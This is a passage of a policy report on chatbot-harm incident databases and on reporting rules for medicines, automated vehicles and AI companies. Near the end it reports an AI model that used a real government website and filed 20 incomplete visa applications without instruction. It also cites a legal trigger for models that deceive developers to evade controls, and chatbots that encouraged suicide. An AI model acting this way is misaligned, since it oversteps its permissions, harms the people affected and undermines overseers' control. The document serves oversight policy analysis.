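2. They scaled this up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were American. That gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI had published for possible suicidal planning or intent. Over each year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
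4. They assumed that 60% of the replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The third step applies one figure from October 2025 to two whole years. The estimated exposure therefore triples only because the number of users triples, and the estimate would not reflect any change in how often suicidal people turn to chatbots. The percentages in the fourth step come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which may not resemble ordinary ones.

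The researchers then compared the two trends and put the result into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per conversation rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per conversation falls | Mitigating | Receding |

Harm per conversation fell by nearly half, so they classified the trend as "mitigating". To calculate the 59% weight for this result, they ran many random combinations of the estimates, letting each harm estimate be off by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by about 1.5.

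The incident database was supposed to set a minimum for the harm estimate. But a minimum of at most 110,025 makes practically no difference to an estimate of 4 million. The analysis started from news reports but ended up depending on company telemetry.

The yearly totals also hide a reversal. The same inputs give roughly 360,000 bad conversations in the last three months of 2025, compared with an average of 600,000 a quarter in 2024. If OpenAI's test results are a fair guide, the number of bad conversations was already falling by the end of 2025, even though it rose for the year overall. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

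### What the news covers more and less

Before the first big lawsuits, the press paid little attention to the kind of harm chatbots do to their users. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify the negative effects of AI and sort them into seven categories. The category that includes overreliance and unsafe use got the least coverage, at 9.3%. The AI Incident Database assigns Setzer's and Raine's deaths to this category.

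Coverage of the other risks varied considerably by country.

| Risk | Smallest share of articles | Largest share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Israel, 25.1% | South Africa, 44.6% |
| Malicious use | United States, 31.1% | Australia, 38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | India, 15.5% | Israel, 25.9% |
| Misinformation | Israel, 15.4% | Australia, 21.9% |

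Coverage in the United States also varied with outlets' politics. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets. They also covered discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% compared with 24.9%), and some of those articles were about AI being biased against conservatives. In articles about people's relationships with AI, right-wing outlets focused more on loneliness, while left-wing outlets focused more on doctors trusting AI too readily. An editor's politics may therefore affect whether they consider a companion app newsworthy.

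These numbers are dated for chatbots because the sample ends in the month Setzer's mother sued. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Paywalls matter here because The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, which broke several of the main chatbot stories, both charge readers.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries in the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and health, and finds that over time some have gained coverage, some have lost it, and others come and go. It measures each theme's share of the total, so a theme can seem to decline even as its coverage grows. If stories about chatbots and children doubled while all other stories tripled, for example, child safety's share would fall.

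The overall count is also biased in two opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could use incident data, points out that growing public interest in AI raises the count, but that a single failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. That seems plausible for chatbots, because the twentieth lawsuit over a suicide won't get 38 articles.

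Attention also favours some companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes in saying that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking ones.

The best evidence on harms to children is a collection of 1,331 incidents compiled by Jiao and colleagues. They took 1,143 of these from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, so 86% had been through the OECD's automated process. The most common direct harm was sexualization of children, mostly in fake images, with 316 incidents. There were 131 incidents of sexual exploitation, 79 of addiction or compulsive use, and 69 of self-harm.

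The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most. A fake nude picture of a classmate is a definite event that a school or the police may deal with, but when a child gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is no specific event for a reporter to cover. They conclude that slow harms are probably under-counted. They can't say by how much, because their data come from the same databases that under-count them.

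None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform always told the story, because a database that starts from published articles gives children no way to report what happened to them. Children can report it themselves, as 12 of the 13 under-18s in the Human Line Project's data did by filling in the form.

Jiao and colleagues also ask who finds these incidents. If it is mostly investigative journalists, they write, society is depending on a small number of specialized reporters, which would itself be a failure of governance. But they didn't record which channel each incident came from, so even the largest study of its kind doesn't show whether journalists find most of them.

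### How long an entry takes

The databases include incidents only after they become public, so they can't reveal a harm sooner than the press or the courts do. That can take a long time, as three deaths show.

| Case | Death | First public account | Actual delay | Incident date in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 days | 28 February 2024 |
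| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days | 11 April 2025 |
| Sophie Rottenberg | February 2025 | 18 August 2025 | 171 to 198 days | 18 August 2025 |

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), the editors added Raine's death on the day his parents sued. Nearly all of the 137 days between his death and the entry had passed before anyone outside the case could have submitted the incident.

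Rottenberg's parents found her conversations with ChatGPT five months after she died at 29. Her mother, Laura Reiley, is a journalist and wrote an essay about the conversations in The New York Times, which few bereaved parents could do. For Incident 1190, the AI Incident Database's editors used the essay's publication date as the incident date and explained this in a note. Anyone who downloads the dates without the notes will calculate a delay of zero days for a case that took about six months to become public.

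With only three cases, a mistake like that has a large effect. The average delay is about 186 days if Rottenberg's delay is taken as the middle of its range, but recording her delay as zero would lower the average to 125 days. The mistake could also put a death in the wrong year, which matters for studies that compare years.

### What the databases are good for

The usual defence of the databases is that they give a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues call it a "hard lower bound", because the true amount of harm can't be less than what is already on record. That claim is too strong for chatbots, because the record includes allegations that a court may reject, tests without victims, duplicates, and composites whose size is only a language model's estimate. The argument is much better with those removed. Six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking in 2025 is a believable minimum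 for credible allegations, and surely far below the real number. But such a count still can't measure risk, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

A second benefit is a shared vocabulary. The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. If a Canadian regulator and a Japanese one both used it, researchers could at least compare their reports. But people may still apply the same terms inconsistently. Jiao and colleagues had two coders independently classify 150 incidents. The coders' agreement on what had gone wrong was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers consider enough only for tentative conclusions. The AI Incident Database automates some of its classification, and Booth reported that nobody had yet fully validated the method.

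The best argument for the databases is that they keep a record after news coverage stops. The entry on Setzer's death starts with the lawsuit of October 2024, and the editors added the settlement 15 months later. It puts the complaint, the company's promises of new safety features and the outcome in one place, which no single newspaper article does. Richards and colleagues think the AI Incident Database is most useful as this kind of record. It seldom has enough technical detail to teach engineers how to avoid a failure, but it shows how companies and lawmakers reacted and which incidents got no reaction.

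The database's editors have also argued for years about when a harm begins and whether a thousand similar failures count as one incident. Any government that collects its own reports will face the same questions. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where reporting is required, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs, and no log can show whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

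## Compulsory reporting for medicines and automated vehicles

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects and other damage in more than 10,000 babies. No authority was comparing births across hospitals, so the warning came from doctors who happened to see enough affected babies. The company withdrew the drug only in November 1961, after a paediatrician in Hamburg linked a run of cases to it. An obstetrician in Sydney made the same connection independently.

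Governments then stopped relying on that kind of luck to discover the harms of medicines. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects in 1964, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now collects reports through its MedWatch programme. American regulators began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles in 2021. Reporting in both industries still misses a great deal, and anyone designing a similar system for chatbots can learn at least as much from its failures as from its successes.

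### Who reports a side effect

Companies that sell medicines must report the side effects they hear about. In the United States, they must do so within 15 days if the effect is serious and the label doesn't mention it. Doctors and patients may report too but generally don't have to, so a company's duty often begins only when somebody volunteers the information. For medical devices, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports the FDA receives. That is good evidence that companies obey the law, but they may have learned of the problems from other people.

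Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues, which compared official reports with the results of closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices and found that about 94% of side effects had gone unreported. The paper also covers toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which large areas of skin come away. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national programme received reports of about 4% of them, or roughly 27.

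At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. If hospitals report 4% of cases, each report represents 25 patients, but at 71.6% it represents 1.4. Estimating the number of patients from the number of reports therefore requires knowing the reporting rate, which evidently varies a lot.

Skin peeling soon after a patient starts a new drug is among the easiest side effects to connect to their cause. If doctors reported so few of these cases, a voluntary form for chatbot harm would probably do no better, even with much more publicity than the Human Line Project's form had.

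### How analysts compute a safety signal

Side-effect databases, like the incident databases, lack exposure figures. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* lists this among the limitations of the European Union's database. Analysts work around this by comparing reports with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. One common version is the reporting odds ratio.

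Suppose a database contains these reports. All the numbers are invented.

| | Liver injury | Any other side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about a new drug | 40 | 960 |
| Reports about all other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 |

For the new drug, the odds that a report is about liver injury are 40 to 960. For all other drugs they are 2,000 to 198,000. The ratio between them is:

(40 ÷ 960) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 198,000) ≈ 4.1

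A high ratio can occur by chance when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/2,000 + 1/198,000), and convert the results back. Here the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.7. Under a common rule, a ratio counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and the whole interval is above 1. This ratio meets both conditions, so someone should investigate the drug.

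The method still works when the number of users grows. If twice as many people take the drug, both numbers in its row should double, and the ratio stays at 4.1. That would be useful for chatbots, whose user numbers have grown fast.

But the ratio depends on everything else people report. Suppose the drug also causes a mild rash, which brings in 3,000 more reports. The odds for liver injury fall to 40 to 3,960, the ratio drops to 1, and the signal disappears, although the same 40 people have damaged livers. Complaints about ChatGPT subscriptions could hide reports of delusions in the same way unless someone removed the complaints before calculating the ratio.

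Publicity distorts it in the other direction. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, a study of two lung drugs, warns that media coverage can lead people to over-report particular side effects. It didn't measure the size of this effect. In the example, if a newspaper story about liver injury raised the number of those reports from 40 to 120, the ratio would rise to 12.4 even though the drug was no more dangerous. The extra 80 reports may all be genuine, which would make the count more accurate, but the comparison with other drugs would be less fair because no newspaper ran a story about them. A chatbot register that opened tomorrow would follow well over a year of headlines about ChatGPT and delusions, and very few about its smaller competitors.

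### Crashes of automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

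NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
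| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other crash with less damage | 15th of the next month, if the vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Under the order, notice includes a customer's complaint, a newspaper article or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

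If chatbot companies had been under a duty with that definition, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator within a set time after Allan Brooks's first message to its support team.

The 2025 amendment loosened the order. Companies previously had one day to report the worst crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day even if they had learned nothing new. They also had to file a monthly report when there had been no crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates the remaining work at 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies, down from 31,319. That is roughly ten full-time workers across the industry, so cost is a weak argument against this kind of reporting. The order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

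Before the order, only some manufacturers gave the agency timely news of crashes. It now expects more than 9,000 reports and updates a year, and says that those about Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. It publishes the data every month, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, used them to report four more Tesla crashes, including one that the company's filing classed as a remote operator collision. Journalists can use this database as a source, whereas the chatbot databases depend on their reporting. The press still helps to check companies, because NHTSA compares their filings with media reports, police reports and consumer complaints to find omissions.

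### Why the crash data still can't give a rate

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the public can't tell from these figures whether a robotaxi company with 100 crashes is safer than one with 20. In 2026, several commenters asked the agency for changes to the data. It answered that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant to compare manufacturers, and that collecting mileage would add to the burden. That is reasonable if the only purpose is to choose which crashes to investigate, since the agency can request mileage when it opens a case, but it doesn't help passengers choose between robotaxi companies.

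The crash counts also depend on how closely each company monitors its cars, so better monitoring can make a manufacturer's cars look more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some vehicles transmit crash data almost immediately, while the manufacturer of a privately owned Level 2 car may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

The figures from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, because the amendment removed some minor crashes from the order. A fall in reports could come from the new damage threshold instead of safer driving. NHTSA also doesn't collect reports of near misses. It told commenters that requiring companies to report these, or cases where the automation successfully intervened, would be too burdensome.

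### What Cruise left out

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to its own summary of a law firm's investigation. In a video call that morning, employees described the crash to NHTSA but didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

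That afternoon Cruise filed its compulsory one-day report. The form required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the ten-day report of 11 October also omitted it. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash.

NHTSA had asked for the video and received a full copy on 3 October. The agency says it discovered the omission by watching the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the footage it initially saw ended when the car first stopped (California DMV, 2023). Officials heard about the rest from another government agency, asked for the complete video and got it on 13 October. Eleven days later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*,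 2023).

Cruise said it had intended to play the whole video at every meeting and let it "speak for itself". Fortune (2024) reported the law firm's finding that poor internet connections had prevented this in some cases. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain the omission in the written reports, which didn't depend on a connection and could have been fixed with one more sentence.

Journalists were in a worse position than the regulators because they couldn't compel Cruise to hand over the rest of the video. Cruise showed them an incomplete version because, the law firm found, it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that the company did not correct its account to the media or the public after its officials learned of the full recording.

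Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000, and admitted filing a false report. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA required the company to report its mileage by postcode every 90 days, along with significant software updates, so the agency can evidently require exposure data.

The mandatory report gave NHTSA a false account, which the video exposed. To check a company's report, a chatbot regulator would need the full conversation and a record of what the company's systems flagged. A company's summary could be accurate and still omit important messages, as the dispute over Adam Raine's chats suggests.

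### Which features mattered

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. These dimensions also fit road vehicles easily, though road vehicles weren't among their cases.

| Dimension | Medicines | Automated vehicles |
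|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly learning about risks | Finding defects and enforcing the law |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, doctors and patients, to the drug regulator | Named companies, to NHTSA; the public can complain |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Crashes, but no near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory for companies, mostly voluntary for others | Compulsory, with daily fines |
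| Anonymity | Regulator protects patients' identities | Company named, personal details removed |
| What happens next | Signal analysis, new warnings, withdrawal | Public data, investigations, recalls |

Reporting systems work better when several kinds of people can report. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation authority receives reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Consumers rarely go directly to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of those who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. A chatbot regulator that waited for users to write in would therefore miss most of what they had told the company, so the company should have to forward serious complaints.

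A vague trigger makes it easier for companies to avoid reporting. When NHTSA's rules were unclear, car manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied was a safety issue. When some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies didn't report these thefts even if the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The crash order avoids much of this problem by using triggers that are hard to dispute, such as an air bag going off.

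NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary system that has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers. It removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation authority can't use the reports to punish them. Railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the system would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and employees have almost no unions to help run it. It could still suit individual employees, such as those at OpenAI who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

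Protecting company reports from use in court might also make them franker. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. But chatbot victims' families rely on discovery to find out what a company knew, and this protection would deny them some of that evidence. Wei and Heim observe that a single system rarely achieves both industry learning and accountability, and they suggest separate ones. For chatbots, that could mean a confidential channel for near misses and a compulsory, public one for deaths and serious injuries.

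Enforcing reporting rules also seems to change how companies behave. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. But companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records in the first place. A chatbot law would therefore need to specify what companies must log and how long they must keep it.

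### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

A chatbot is more like a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance than a robotaxi. The driver uses the car for his own purposes, the manufacturer may hear of an accident only if he complains, and it is often unclear how much he was responsible. A robotaxi carries cameras and sensors, its operator monitors it constantly, and bystanders can see the damage from a crash.

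Even then, police or a tow truck driver will probably see the car. With medicines, the prescription and the patient's symptoms often end up in the same medical record, where a doctor or researcher can connect them. With chatbots, the company has the conversation and a hospital or coroner has a record of the outcome. Neither normally sees what the other has unless a relative finds the conversation on the user's phone.

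Delayed harm is a separate problem. NHTSA can use a 30-second window because a steering error leads to a crash almost at once, but a delusion may take weeks to develop, and a longer window would pick up many coincidences. If nine in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average, about 1,400 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on anyone. If the company had to report every user who died within a week of a conversation, assuming it could learn of the deaths at all, the few in which the chatbot played a part would be hard to find among the rest.

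A better trigger for reporting would combine something in the conversation with outside evidence of harm, such as a family's complaint that the chatbot had encouraged a suicide. The company could report the allegation within days and add the relevant chats later, much as car manufacturers update their first reports.

Unlike drug regulators and NHTSA, chatbot companies can count their users and conversations precisely, and they know which model answered each message. A regulator with this information could see whether reports of delusions rose after an update, and whether they rose faster than use. It would need the information soon after each release because a version may not last long, as when OpenAI's most flattering version of ChatGPT was gone within a week.

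## Laws that require AI companies to report incidents

No American law gives chatbot companies a deadline for reporting that a user died after talking to their product, while robotaxi companies must report a fatal crash to American regulators within five days. California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to report some things, but the strictest American deadlines apply to catastrophes, and California's law on companion chatbots requires only yearly totals.

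| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The same developers | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
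| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing guaranteed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days, or 10 after a death | National authorities or the AI Office | Nothing guaranteed |
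| SB 243, California (reports from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | None | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports, online |

The 24-hour warnings in the first two rows go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

### California's and New York's laws on catastrophes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

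- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model and someone dies or is injured.
- Outside a test, the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

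A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The suicides of 51 users of one chatbot wouldn't meet this definition if they were separate incidents.

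The clause on loss of control doesn't require a minimum number of victims, and the law doesn't define "loss of control". A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's rules. That argument seems weak, because the rest of the law is about models that act on their own or escape their operators, whereas a chatbot that gives a terrible answer is still responding to its user.

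New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, while the New York act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time under the New York law by putting off a formal conclusion.

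Both states require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. A sample form published by Sidhu and colleagues also has fields for the model's name and version, who was affected, and what may have contributed to the event.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The state offices must review companies' reports but don't have to review the public's. Under both laws, a developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a way for people to contact it. That could have helped the mother in Utah who couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI, though neither law requires the company to reply.

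Only the states' attorneys general can seek penalties for failing to report. In both states, the penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York office can add reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to ask for data on chatbot injuries, but a company would probably object that the act is about catastrophes.

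### What the EU's two duties cover

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives the starting date, and the National Law Review confirms that this year's amendments didn't postpone these duties. For models already on the market before the duties began, which would have included GPT-4o, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

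An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Because a single death qualifies, Article 55 is much more relevant to chatbots than either of the American laws on catastrophes.

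act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article's deadline, "without undue delay", which is vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more precise and gives companies up to 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires a provider to report an incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days.

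But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define most of these systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An ordinary chatbot isn't classed as high-risk. If a school used one to mark exams, the marking system would be high-risk, but Article 73 wouldn't cover a pupil's conversation with the same chatbot about suicide.

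Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model will generally report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. That should make it easier to compare incidents across countries than if each country kept its own records. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU doesn't have to combine or publish the reports it receives under the two articles.

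### SB 243 and the number of crisis referrals

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whatever the size of the company. Character.AI clearly fits that description, and ChatGPT arguably does too, since it remembers earlier conversations and many people use it for companionship.

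Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service, and must publish details of the procedure. People injured by a violation can sue. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with the number of crisis service referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of their procedures. The report can't contain personal information, and the office must post the data online.

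Of the five duties, only this one guarantees that the public will see data about ordinary chatbot use. But a count of referrals can't show whether risk is rising unless the company also publishes its number of users. It also leaves out people who told the chatbot they were suicidal and got no referral, so a company with a poor detector would report a reassuringly low number.

### Would these laws have caught the known cases?

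The next table assumes that each law had been in force and had applied to the company and its model. The dates are the latest on which a duty to report would have begun.

| Case | SB 53, RAISE and Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules on romance with children | No | Probably not | No |
| Thongbue Wongbandue's death | No | Probably, early August 2025 | No |
| Adam Raine's death | No | Probably, 26 August 2025 | Only as part of a yearly total |
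| Delusions in 2025 | No | Only serious cases the company heard about | Only users it referred to a crisis service |
| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | No | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge attack | No | Possibly, 12 February 2026 | No |

Every entry in the first column is the same because none of these chatbots met the EU's definition of a high-risk system, and no case involved a stolen model, a model escaping control or a catastrophe as the American laws define it.

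**Meta.** None of the laws requires a company to report a bad policy. Article 55 generally requires a report only when someone has been harmed, although a lawyer could argue that Meta's policy breached EU protections for children's rights. SB 243 restricts some sexual content for users the operator knows are children, but the yearly report it requires covers only suicide. Wongbandue's death is different because the chatbot's invitation led indirectly to his fall. Meta may have first heard of his death from Reuters, in which case its duty to report would have begun with the reporter's questions.

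Lawyers for Adam Raine's parents cite software that flagged 377 of his messages, but those flags weren't a serious incident under the AI Act because nobody had yet come to harm. OpenAI presumably learned of his death from the lawsuit. If so, its report would have been due under the code's ten-day limit on 5 September 2025, ten days after the public read about the case.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If those messages counted as crisis referrals under SB 243, his conversations would have added more than 100 to a total that looks like evidence of a safeguard working.

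A hospital stay for delusions would surely count as serious harm to health, but OpenAI would have to report it only if it knew about the stay and thought a link to ChatGPT reasonably likely. The people who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025 described discoveries rather than injuries. Allan Brooks did report psychological harm to the support team, which should at least have led someone to check whether the company had to report it. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania wouldn't have triggered a duty to report, because it describes conversations and doesn't identify anyone who came to harm.

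In June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, there was no victim, so Article 55 didn't apply. SB 53's 24-hour rule mentions law enforcement, but it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Even the shooting itself doesn't seem to qualify, because the shooter killed eight people and carried out the attack herself. SB 53's new whistleblower protections probably wouldn't have helped the employees who wanted to call the police, because those protections cover warnings about catastrophic risks or violations of the law.

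After the attack, OpenAI's duty to report under Article 55 depends on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths or only recorded what the attacker was thinking. OpenAI knew of the connection by 12 February 2026, when it contacted the Canadian police. A ten-day deadline starting then would have fallen on 22 February, two days after The Wall Street Journal's story.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that SB 53's deception clause is the only trigger in that law or the AI Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm. It proposes that companies also raise the alarm before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The proposal mainly concerns risks such as weapons and stolen models. The third condition fits Tumbler Ridge well,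 since OpenAI had the conversations and the police knew about the shooter's fire and the guns. OpenAI's employees disagreed about the other two.

### Reporting duties elsewhere

Most other countries require less reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, has 105 entries on reporting serious incidents. Of these, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and the other 78 record that a provision is missing. Only two of Britain's 44 relevant AI provisions are about incident reporting.

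The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has urged the British government to find out about new harms through incident reports, "not through the news". It gives AI companions as an example and mentions the Belgian man who died in 2023. Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to count their referrals to the police, but it doesn't include a general duty to report injuries.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

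In September 2026 the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes rules that apply only in particular situations. For example, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also has a law on leaks of personal data, but neither kind of rule covers a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

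The federal government became more active the following month, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had done things nobody told them to do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

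The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It isn't clear which law the demand is based on or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

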